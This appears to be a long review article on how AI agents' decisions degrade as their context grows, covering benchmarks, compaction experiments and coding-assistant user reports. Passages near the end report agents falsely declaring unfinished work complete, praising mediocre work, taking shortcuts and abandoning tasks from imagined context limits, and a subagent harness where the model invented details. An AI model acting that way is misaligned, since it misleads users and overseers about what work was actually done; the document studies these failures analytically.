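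GPT-4.1 and o4-mini most commonly failed by getting stuck in a loop, repeating an unsuccessful action until they ran out of steps. This happened in 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's, although the prompt told them not to repeat the previous action and to try to break out of loops. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often ran out of steps while still exploring, often on the wrong pages. The mix of failures showed no clear trend with length.

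The team also had the model summarise the history relevant to the task in a separate call before each step. At 150,000 tokens this modestly improved three of the four models, even though the summary made the context slightly longer. In a few runs the agent continued with the inserted task even though the summary was relevant, so it chose wrongly despite having the information. The models all came out between February and April 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

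### The same office task with more to read

In LOCA-bench, the agent gathers the long context itself. One of the 15 tasks is to find the details of final exams in a university's course system and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, exams and messages, and adds exceptions, such as courses without an exam, and irrelevant announcements. The agent's instructions stay the same however many courses the program creates.

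Zeng and colleagues made five versions of every task at each of seven sizes, or 75 versions per size. A script measures the size of each version by fetching all the text that an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. A run succeeds only if the final file or database matches the correct one. The table shows the success rates of five of the seven models, in per cent.

| Size (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
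|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| 16,000 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| 32,000 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 38.7 |
| 64,000 | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 25.3 |
| 96,000 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| 128,000 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256,000 | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 2.7 |

The models have no common threshold. Between 32,000 and 96,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly 39 percentage points and GPT-5.2 lost 16. Opus was far ahead at the smallest size but level with GPT-5.2 at 96,000 tokens. (With so few runs behind each figure, a gap of ten points between two models may be due to chance.)

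An agent's context could be longer or shorter than these sizes. At the 128,000-token size, the average run was 141,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, 101,000 for Gemini 3 Flash, and 433,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, which is more than twice Opus's window of 200,000. When a run outgrew the window, the harness dropped the oldest text, and the agent had to fetch again whatever it still needed. Opus's scores at the largest sizes therefore reflect the loss of history as well as its length.

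Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw at small sizes. In the exam task, an agent used the announcements in the course system but ignored the emails. Another agent was told to keep the column names of an existing file but made up its own without opening the file. A third read a machine's vibration correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. A fourth had to find all the products that met certain criteria in an online shop. It fetched the first 100, found no match, and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

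### More work and more chances to fail

A bigger version of a task usually has more steps, so even a small error rate per step makes more runs fail, as in the running-total task. An agent that enters each exam correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets a schedule of 20 exams entirely right in 90% of runs, but a schedule of 200 in only 37%.

Real errors tend to cluster, so this calculation exaggerates the fall. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on legal tasks with at least 23 grading criteria each. The model met 90.8% of the criteria on average, but met all of them in only 19.1% of attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed a task with 23 criteria about 11% of the time, and a task with 56, the median number, less than 1% of the time. Strict scoring still turns a small error rate into a large failure rate, especially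 on larger tasks.

A habit that is harmless in a small environment can also cause errors in a larger one. If an agent reads only the first page of a product list, and each page holds 100 products, it sees the whole catalogue of a shop with 80 products but not that of a larger shop. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the long tool output led the agent in their example to wrongly conclude that it had checked the whole catalogue. But it might have stopped after one page in a short context too. For most of the models, the number of tool calls stopped rising at about 96,000 tokens although the amount of material kept growing, which fits either explanation.

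A success rate can therefore fall because the agent has more text in its context, has to get more steps right, or faces harder steps. LOCA-bench changes all three together.

### Different harnesses at the same size

Zeng and colleagues also changed the harness while keeping the size at 128,000 tokens, so the amount of work stayed the same. The largest gains across models came from letting the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result.

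| Success rate at 128,000 tokens (%) | Ordinary harness | Model writes programs | Harness reports remaining space |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

The programs shortened the average run by 25% to 46%, because intermediate results never entered the context. But a program also goes through every page of a catalogue and copies numbers exactly, so it would probably help even if long contexts did no harm.

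For the results in the last column, the harness added a message after each tool call stating how much of the model's context window was left. Gemini's success rate rose by 12 points, while its average run grew from 101,000 to 142,000 tokens. Stopping too early therefore seems to have been a bigger problem for Gemini than reading too much. The same message appears to have worsened DeepSeek's performance.

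Deleting old tool results or replacing the history with a summary changed success by less than three points in all three models. But for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the harness did this only after a run reached 200,000 tokens. Their average runs were shorter than that, so the harness probably left many of them unchanged.

A more elaborate harness can also lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% with the ordinary harness and 26.7% with Anthropic's Claude Agent software, which lets a model delegate work to other copies of itself. On some tasks, the model started many copies without giving them the tools they needed. Their useless reports filled the context, and the model invented some of the details.

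### How much of the text a question needs

AgentLongBench keeps the total length constant and varies how much of the text a question depends on. Its histories are records of a game in which a player tries to guess a hidden item, such as a Pokémon in one version. Each wrong guess gets a reply that compares it with the hidden item attribute by attribute. The player can also use a search tool. A script played the games and the models then answered questions about the records, so the benchmark tests how well models read a history rather than how well they act.

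In one format, the search tool returned only items that met every condition of a search, so it took hundreds of rounds to build a long history. In the other, it returned a full list of items for each condition, so the history reached the same length in far fewer rounds. For each question, Fang and colleagues counted the tokens that a model must go through to find and combine the evidence. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy with 128,000 tokens of history.

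| Search results | Question is about | Tokens needed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full lists | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2 |
| Matching items only | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Matching items only | The search results | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Full lists | The search results | 11,440 | 25.3 |

Accuracy falls as the number of tokens needed rises, although the total length is the same in every row. The first two rows cover the same kinds of question but differ by 21 points. If the main problem were attention spread over the whole context, those two scores should be about equal. The result fits better with Jev's difficulty in gathering scattered facts before choosing an action.

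The evidence is limited to four averages from one model. The formats also differ in the number of rounds, and questions about search results may be harder for other reasons.

Total length still affected performance in much longer histories. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, and at a million tokens GPT-4.1 scored below 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40%.

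Some questions were too hard at any length. When models had to name the item that fitted every clue, GPT-4.1 was right roughly 30% to 40% of the time in the shorter Pokémon histories. When Fang and colleagues replaced all the names with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model scored close to zero. The clues were enough to identify the item in both versions, so the models had probably relied on what they knew about Pokémon from training.

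The study also tested memory systems that store the history outside the context and give the model only selected parts. At most lengths, these did worse than the same model with the full record. Leaving out any one clue in this game can make the answer impossible to find.

### A codebase that gets worse

A coding agent's earlier decisions change the project as well as the history. Suppose the agent's first three repairs of the login bug each add a workaround without removing the earlier ones. The fourth repair has to work with all three, so it is harder than the first, even for a new agent with an empty history. Compaction wouldn't help, because it shortens the history but leaves the workarounds in the code.

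A damaged codebase can lower the value of the best action available. If the best possible repair now works only 40% of the time, an agent that always chooses it has no regret but still fails 60% of the time. Context rot makes the agent choose something worse than the best repair. If a benchmark has an agent make a series of changes to the same project and records only whether each one works, its results can't show whether failures come from the damaged codebase or from context rot.

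A researcher could separate the effects of the damaged code from those of the session's history by stopping after the third repair and giving identical copies of the code to the old session and a new one. If both do equally badly, the code is the more likely cause. If the new session does much better, the problem lies in the old session's history. Giving the old session the original, undamaged code would be less useful, because its history would then describe workarounds that no longer exist. Pakhomov and colleagues found that such mismatches between the history and the actual situation themselves cause errors.

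### Newer models

Models have improved since these benchmarks appeared. GraphWalks tests how well a model reads long texts. It fills the context with a list of links between nodes in a network, and the model must name the nodes that a search from a given start would reach. The website Agentpedia lists GraphWalks scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. A model loses credit for nodes it misses and for nodes it names wrongly.

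| Model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

Opus 4.8 lost 17.8 points between the two lengths and Mythos 5 lost 11.7, about a third less. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on another GraphWalks task, where it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one. The type of question therefore made a large difference even at the same length.

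Newer models do not always handle long contexts better than older ones. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but worse at finding several facts in a long text.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports results on Toolathlon, the benchmark from which LOCA-bench took its tasks. Five Claude models completed between 75% and 81% of its 108 tasks. Runs averaged only 20 to 25 turns and the tasks were their usual size, so these scores don't show how the models would perform if the same tasks grew.

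Each model tried every task three times, which helps to show whether its failures are consistent. Fable 5.1 failed 72 of its 324 attempts, and 60 of those failures came from 20 tasks that it failed all three times. A majority vote would therefore have corrected few of them. Fable 5.1 looks more consistently wrong than undecided, although three attempts can't show whether it made the same mistake each time. Safety filters also ended four of the failed attempts.

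Runs are much longer in OSWorld 2.0, where an agent operates a computer for up to 500 actions per task. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full, compared with 36.1% for the older Fable 5. The improvement could come from better choices late in a run or throughout it.

Overall rankings can't settle this either. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the top score on Artificial Analysis' index (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), but the index combines ten tests, and only one is specifically about reasoning over long texts.

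Current agents can finish some very long jobs. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Even at two tokens per line, that code would not fit in a million-token window, so the harness must have supplied it in parts or divided it among several agents. A finished migration also doesn't show how many wrong choices the model made and corrected. Running the newest models on LOCA-bench at its original sizes would measure more directly how far the decline has moved.

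## Experiments that shorten or remove the history

If a long context makes an agent choose worse, shortening it should help, and in some experiments it did. Small models scored higher in mazes and word games when the harness showed them only their latest turns or periodically cleared their history. In other experiments, agents did worse after a cut, or no differently. Cutting text also removes information, so a change in success may come from the missing information rather than the shorter context.

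### Step count as the cause

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents fail at long tasks because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The argument uses the formula given earlier for the running-total task, with *r* for the chance of getting each step right and *H* for the number of steps:

success ≈ *r*ᴴ

Forethought's earlier analysis, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, examined whether agents' success rates fall in a similar way on tasks that take people longer.

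Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of task. In three, the model carried out up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances or editing a short string, and reported the result. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain using a tool that revealed one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with 16. The formula fitted the results better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

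To separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of length, Mittal ran the first three kinds of task in three versions with the same problems. The last column shows how much the log-odds of success changed with each doubling of the number of steps.

| Version | What the model reads | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---:|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
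| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent turns and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All operations in a single turn | −0.40 |

A change of −0.44 multiplies the odds of success by 0.64, and a change of −0.69 halves them. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with two steps would succeed 61% of the time with 32 steps at the first rate and 36% at the second. The natural version also had the highest success at every number of steps. Mittal concludes that step count causes the decline and that cutting the history to save money is likely to backfire.

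The warning about cutting the history is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause, because compression both shortened the context and removed some of the agent's own work. Mittal acknowledges that the agent "loses the scaffold of its own prior reasoning", and the carried-over state may not have replaced everything the agent needed.

Despite its name, the padded version contains no padding. Success fell about as fast in the padded version as in the natural one, which suggests that the back-and-forth of turns isn't the main problem. In both versions, more operations also mean more text, so testing the effect of length would require adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps fixed, as in the padding experiments. The contexts were also probably far below 50,000 tokens, since they contained at most 32 short operations.

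Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but dates from 2024. In 21% of runs, the model produced at least one output that the harness couldn't parse as a valid action. Such failures are probably less common with current agents.

### Projections that don't follow from the formula

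The formula assumes that *r* stays constant, but in Mittal's longer runs average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Some of this drop may be carried-over error, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong too. The rest could come from the longer context or from self-conditioning, so the result doesn't rule out explanations other than the number of steps.

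Mittal also projects success rates for longer tasks, and attributes them to the formula and an average *r* of 0.61. The numbers don't match.

| Steps | Projected success in the paper | Success if *r* = 0.61 | Value of *r* that would give the paper's figure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.0006 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.30 | Less than one in a million | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.24 | Practically zero | 0.99 |

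No single value of *r* produces all four projections. Averaging the curves for many models and tasks could produce figures like these, because the nearly perfect pairs of model and task would keep the average up after the others had fallen to zero. Such an average wouldn't describe any particular agent, so the projected 24% success rate over 100 steps is a poor guide to how a real agent would do.

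### Three experiments with different results

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments over ten rounds. In one task, the models looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients, concentrations and temperatures for a chemical reaction. (The team looked up each result in existing data.)

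When the prompt included the earlier results, the models kept proposing combinations close to those they had already tried. They wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but their choices gave them little new information. Telling them to explore made no difference.

The team then removed the earlier results from the prompts of agents that had a statistical tool. The tool still analysed those results, so the agents could learn from them. The agents now chose uncertain candidates about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard method that deliberately explores.

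The effect on the agents' scores was mixed, and the team couldn't detect a reliable difference. Wider exploration may help when the best candidates are unlike those already tested and hurt when they are similar. The history clearly changed the agents' behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that it increased their regret. Length is also an unlikely cause, because the agents tested at most 100 candidates in each task.

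More history gave better results in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), where a DeepSeek model decided after each round of experiments whether to improve the best program so far, start in a new direction, or stop. The table shows the best result for each amount of history.

| What the model read before deciding | Forecasting error (lower is better) | Image classification accuracy (%) |
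|---|---:|---:|
| No history | 0.4299 | 83.71 |
| The last round | 0.4244 | 84.01 |
| The best solution and the full log | 0.4172 | 84.63 |

The full log was a summary, with one line per round and details only for the latest five. It recorded what each experiment measured but omitted explanations for the results, so that later rounds wouldn't build on a false explanation of one noisy result.

Without the history, the system also had to restart from the original program every round, so some of the gain in the last row comes from keeping the best program rather than from reading about past experiments. The differences are small, and the comparison covers only two tasks and one decision-making model.

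In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot arm using camera images. When they removed the earlier images, runs took less time and performance stayed comparable, although they don't give a success rate for those runs. The latest images usually show where everything is, so the model rarely needs the old ones.

The cut also reduced the share of tokens that the provider could reuse from its cache from over 95% to about 25%. The number it had to process afresh rose seven- to eightfold.

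In the robot tasks with hidden traps, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra needed its history, because a new image can show that a box is locked but not that turning the key clockwise has already failed.

### Needed, useless and misleading text

These results make more sense if one asks how each piece of text affects the next decision. A passage is needed if the agent would choose worse without it, useless if the choice would be just as good, and misleading if the choice would be better. For a passage *x* in a history *h*, the effect on regret is:

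value of *x* = regret(*h* without *x*) − regret(*h*)

The value is positive for needed text, zero for useless text and negative for misleading text. The research log was needed, and most of the old camera images were useless. The records of failed commands in ALFWorld were probably misleading, because deleting them raised the success rate.

Unlike an ideal reasoner, a language model may do worse on average with an entirely accurate record. After an agent fails to fix a login bug, it can use the record of its edit to avoid repeating it, but the record can also make the model more likely to write the same edit again. Whether the record helps the agent depends on which effect is stronger.

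The value of a passage also depends on the rest of the history. Deleting one page of irrelevant test output may change nothing, while deleting 500 such pages helps because the model no longer has to find its evidence among them. The harm in that case comes from the length of the history, but if deleting a single false diagnosis helps as much, it comes from the content.

### The same record at two moments

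In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that a passage's value can change during a task. They saved an agent's state at several points and continued from each in three ways: keeping a record of failed actions, compressing it into a short summary, or dropping it. The environment and the rest of the history stayed the same.

In one task, Qwen3-8B was building a course schedule and had tried six courses that didn't fit a particular slot. The agent was tested with the record of its earlier steps kept, compressed into a summary, or dropped, five times each at every point, using the same record and summary throughout. At step 15, it succeeded in all five runs with the record kept and in none with it compressed or dropped. The summary still listed the six courses and said that they had failed, so missing facts alone don't easily explain the difference.

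From step 17 onward, the agent succeeded with all three options. At step 27, it filled the slot correctly in two steps with either the record or the summary, and the summary saved 1,908 tokens in the remaining steps. With neither, it took 12 steps and used more than three times as many tokens. A harness that compresses history at a fixed length or age would not adjust to such changes.

The team also compared the three options across six kinds of planning task. The table shows the average success rates.

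| Model | Record kept (%) | Record compressed (%) | Record dropped (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3 | 81.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5 | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.9 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

All five models succeeded most often with the full record. In four of them, summarizing the record lowered success more than removing it did. The summaries came from a fixed template, so a model might write better ones.

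The choice of tasks favoured keeping the history, because the team used only tasks that the agent had already completed once with its full history. This excluded tasks that the agent had failed because its history misled it. Each change affected only one block of the history, so the experiment measures the value of that block rather than the effect of a much shorter context.

Shortening the record often made the rest of the run longer. In Qwen3-4B's runs that succeeded both with and without compression, compression increased total prompt tokens by 9,488 on average. A rule that edited the record only when it predicted the edit would be safe did better. In Hunyuan-A13B, it changed the record at 43% of the saved points and saved about 2% of the tokens, but the success rate stayed the same, so decisions did not improve.

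### When compaction goes wrong

Compaction changes the length, wording and content of a history at once. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents with compaction, points out that the final result of a task is weak evidence about any one summary, because many later actions and summaries also affect that result.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, describe an extreme case from training a command-line agent. The requested summaries were too long for the space available, and 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, their runs grew from 22 to 30 turns on average, and more of them ran out of time. The agents had too little history, though someone who saw only the longer runs might have blamed context length. This was a fault in one training run rather than a controlled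 comparison, so it doesn't show how much a working summary would have helped.

A summary that looks complete can still leave out a fact the agent needs. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), omissions caused about 90% of the compaction failures examined. In one web search, the agent had partly confirmed a candidate called Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian. The summary mentioned only Declan and Brian, so the agent never returned to Tom, who was the right answer.

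Other summaries introduced false instructions. One coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. Its summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program by following it. The agent had no way to notice the mistake because the original text was gone.

To fix this, the team lets the agent take its next few steps with the original history while another model call writes the summary. A third call checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in those steps, and corrects it if not. Between 88% and 100% of the errors first showed up within three steps, so even a short overlap is enough to catch most of them. The method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points compared with ordinary compaction.

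### Summaries compared with simple deletion

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether summarising the history works better than dropping its oldest text. They ran the model MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks in AppWorld, where an agent can usually look up forgotten information again. With limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising or slightly better. At the tightest limit, however, the success rate was 72.8% with summarising and 42.2% with dropping. The agent did worse with either method than with the full history.

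The team also restored the same situation at 590 points where compaction had occurred and let the agent continue with and without the new summary. With the summary, the environment blocked or rejected the agent's first action more often, by about 11 cases per 100, and the agent repeated earlier actions more often. Since the situation was the same, the way the history was presented must have caused the difference.

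In a separate test, they sampled 24 possible next actions at each decision without running them. They measured how far the action probabilities moved from those with the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The shift was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary followed by the exact text of recent turns, 0.233 when a new summary replaced that text, and 0.289 when the recent turns were missing. These shifts don't show whether the actions got worse, but the blocked actions suggest that some did.

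Shorter contexts also made the agent less consistent. The team ran each task twice and compared the share solved at least once with the share solved both times. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the expected gap between the two is:

2*p*(1 − *p*)

The gap is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and largest when it succeeds half the time. The gap widened as the limit tightened, so compression made the agent succeed only some of the time on tasks it had solved reliably before. The agent looks more like the undecided one in the earlier example than the confidently wrong one, although an agent can be certain at every step and still get different results on different runs.

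For coding agents, removing only tool output may be enough. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared summarising the history with hiding old tool results. On SWE-bench Verified, hiding them cost half as much as keeping everything and solved as many tasks as summarising, or slightly more. The agent's own actions stay in the history, and it can reopen a file if it needs the contents again. Mittal's compressed version, by contrast, removed some of the agent's own work.

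Models can also learn to write better summaries. According to *CompactionRL* (2026), training a model on its summaries as well as its actions helped it keep useful details and reduced repeated exploration after compaction.

### Continuous folding

In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a web-search agent to condense its history at every step, not just when the history reaches a limit. Its context contains the latest action and result in full, along with a list of short summaries of earlier steps. Before acting again, the agent either adds a summary of the latest step to the list or combines that step and several earlier summaries into one summary.

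With separate summaries, an important detail can stay untouched in its own summary instead of being rewritten each time with the whole history. If each rewrite had a hypothetical 1% chance of losing a detail, the detail would survive 100 rewrites only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

After 100 turns, the agent's context held about 7,000 tokens on average, 92% fewer than with a complete history. Its accuracy kept improving as the team raised the limit on turns to 256, while GLM-4.5, a much larger model with a complete history, stopped improving after 64. But the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from folding.

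In one run, the agent spent steps 6 to 16 on an unsuccessful line of search. It replaced those 11 steps with a note that the approach had failed, then tried another. A note like this keeps the conclusion and removes repeated queries that the model might otherwise copy. But if the agent gives up on the right approach too early, the note is misleading, and the evidence that could correct it is no longer in the context.

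## Reports from coding assistants in long sessions

Users of coding assistants describe much the same decline that the experiments try to measure, in which an assistant retries a failed fix, contradicts an earlier decision, ignores an instruction, or stops before the work is done. The reports cover real projects, and some sessions run to several hundred thousand tokens, a length few experiments reach. But the reports are anecdotes, and hardly any include a test of the same decision with a shorter history. People are also more likely to write about a session that went wrong.

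### Where users place the onset

In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that many Aider users reported the same. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) put the boundary between a model's "smart zone" and "dumb zone" at around 100,000 tokens, whatever the window size. In an online discussion in June 2026, developers gave figures for particular models.

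| Date | Model | Reported onset (tokens) |
|---|---|---:|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek | 25,000–30,000 |
| May 2026 | Not specified | About 100,000 |
| June 2026 | GLM | 120,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 350,000 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | No trouble noticed beyond 400,000 |

The last three rows come from one developer, who described the testing as limited. Others in the discussion disagreed. One tried to keep Opus below 60,000 tokens, and another routinely worked at 500,000 to 800,000 without seeing the problem.

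The figures suggest that newer models can handle longer contexts before their performance declines, but the token counts exaggerate the improvement because Opus 4.8 splits text into smaller tokens than Opus 4.6 did. By Anthropic's estimates, 200,000 tokens hold about 150,000 words with the older tokenizer, and 350,000 tokens hold about 194,000 words with the newer one. The reported onset of decline therefore came 75% later in tokens but only about 30% later in words.

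### Repeated actions and failed repairs

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved when Google's engineers had it play Pokémon. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans. The report calls this anecdotal. The engineers could read the agent's full record, so their account is stronger evidence than a user's impression, but it covers one game and includes no comparison with a shorter history.

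The same agent also pursued impossible goals. Breunig (2026) explains in *The State of Context Engineering* that the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink, which is lemonade in the original 1996 game and tea in the 2004 remake. Gemini's game had no tea, but the agent spent many hours looking for it. In *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, Breunig quotes the report's explanation that misinformation had got into the agent's goals and summary, where it could take a very long time to undo.

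Chroma began testing input length after a researcher, who went on to lead the tests, read records of an agent working on SWE-bench and noticed that it made "nonsensical choices" later in its runs, such as repeating a mistake or losing critical information from earlier. Chroma then tested simpler tasks, in which length was easier to isolate, and found that accuracy fell as the input grew. Those tests don't show that length caused the agent's strange choices, because a late step in a coding run also follows many earlier errors.

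User reports are even harder to interpret. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, Doom666 describes a session that used up a week's allowance after several compactions. The user was a beginner at programming, and the report doesn't show what started the loop.

Repetition can also come from having too little history. In *DeLoop* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B worked through 300 tasks under several rules for managing its context. It looped in 29% of runs with its full history, in 50% to 57% when the harness summarised the history, and in 65% when the harness truncated it.

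### Forgotten decisions and instructions

Gauthier reported that models in long contexts stopped following their standing instructions and couldn't correctly copy code from earlier in the text. In the June 2026 discussion, one developer described a project that needed its own build command. The assistant went back to the standard command after about 120,000 tokens with GLM, or 200,000 to 300,000 with Opus. This is better evidence than a general sense of decline because the wrong command is easy to recognise, but the token counts are one person's estimates, and the developer didn't report how often the same models made the mistake in short sessions.

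A coding assistant can also ignore instructions at the start of a session if it has too many of them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that if a project's instruction file is too long, the model may ignore some of its rules. A user who keeps adding rules as problems appear could therefore make the assistant follow them less reliably, and might blame the length of the conversation instead.

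Some users report that a model agrees to a correction, then contradicts it by repeating its original claim two or more turns later. Course notes from Duke University advise students to start a new session when Codex keeps referring to an old assumption, and warn that a summary may lose the reason for a decision. The notes offer practical tips without measurements, but the tips are consistent with Serval's experiment, in which one reminder often failed to keep a model's count correct.

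### Copying its own style

Good accounts of an assistant copying a style that it introduced itself are hard to find. Some developers say their assistants follow a codebase's conventions well as long as those are consistent. If the assistant wrote much of the code, it may be following its own conventions, and it would copy them in a new session too.

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a blog post, describes a small experiment that comes closer. The blogger gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five tasks, such as fixing a short program and writing three functions from a description. Claude received either about 150,000 tokens of unrelated text, 15 or 25 earlier exchanges about coding, or nothing before the task.

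The unrelated text did no measurable harm. After the earlier exchanges, the model still succeeded every time at four of the tasks, but its success rate at writing the functions fell to 10% after 15 exchanges and to zero after 25. It also began to write its test cases as prose instead of runnable code. The earlier exchanges were written in advance as questions and answers, so the model may have been copying their format, as models did in the running-total experiment.

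The evidence is slight, with only five to ten runs for each combination. A program scored the answers by matching set patterns, so some of the failures may reflect the changed format rather than faulty functions. Even so, the comparison separates the effect of earlier exchanges from that of length, which a long session combines, and the earlier exchanges lowered the scores more than the 150,000 tokens of filler did.

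### Declaring the work finished

Assistants also report that a job is complete when it isn't. Anthropic writes that Claude stops when the work looks done if it has no test to run. In a 2026 post on long-running coding projects, Anthropic says that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when its quality is "obviously mediocre". Anthropic bases this account of its own models on close reading of their logs, but does not say how often this happens.

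Lost history can produce the same mistake. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode summarises earlier work by Anthropic in which an agent took over a project in a new session, saw the existing progress and declared everything finished. A Codex user described a related failure in which the harness compacted the agent's history while the agent was checking one small piece of work. According to the resulting summary, the check was nearly complete, so the agent finished it and marked the whole goal as achieved. In both cases the context was short when the mistake occurred.

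### Shortcuts near a perceived limit

An assistant may also stop early because it treats its context as nearly full. The best-known account is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's engineers found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be acting as if its window was about to run out, even with plenty of room left. They called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

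Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough to prevent it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. The engineers then found a better remedy. They turned on the model's million-token window but capped each session at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally.

That remedy is the main reason to think the agent took shortcuts in response to a perceived limit. It made the window appear larger without changing how much text the agent could accumulate. If the length of the context had caused the shortcuts, the change would have made no difference. However, Cognition didn't publish success rates with and without it.

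Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. It found that compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, although compaction shortens the context and so should have helped if length were the cause. Clearing the context completely and handing written notes to a new agent did work. With Claude Opus 4.5 the behaviour largely disappeared, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets became "dead weight", since they added overhead and solved nothing. By mid-2026 Cognition was leaving Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, according to *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in reporting good news.

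In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in short prompts. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. All the solutions fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes gave up and wrote that the answer would be too long.

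| Model | Failures in which the model gave up citing its limits (%) |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 |

These failures occurred without a long history, so length can't explain them. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed this worry, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Models were asked afterwards how many tokens their answers had taken. Those that had expressed the worry overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%.

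The worry about limits may partly be a sign that the model was already failing. The team trained gpt-oss-20b on successful solutions that didn't mention limits, using puzzles with even numbers of disks, and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of such worries fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of the attempts would evidently have failed even without the worry.

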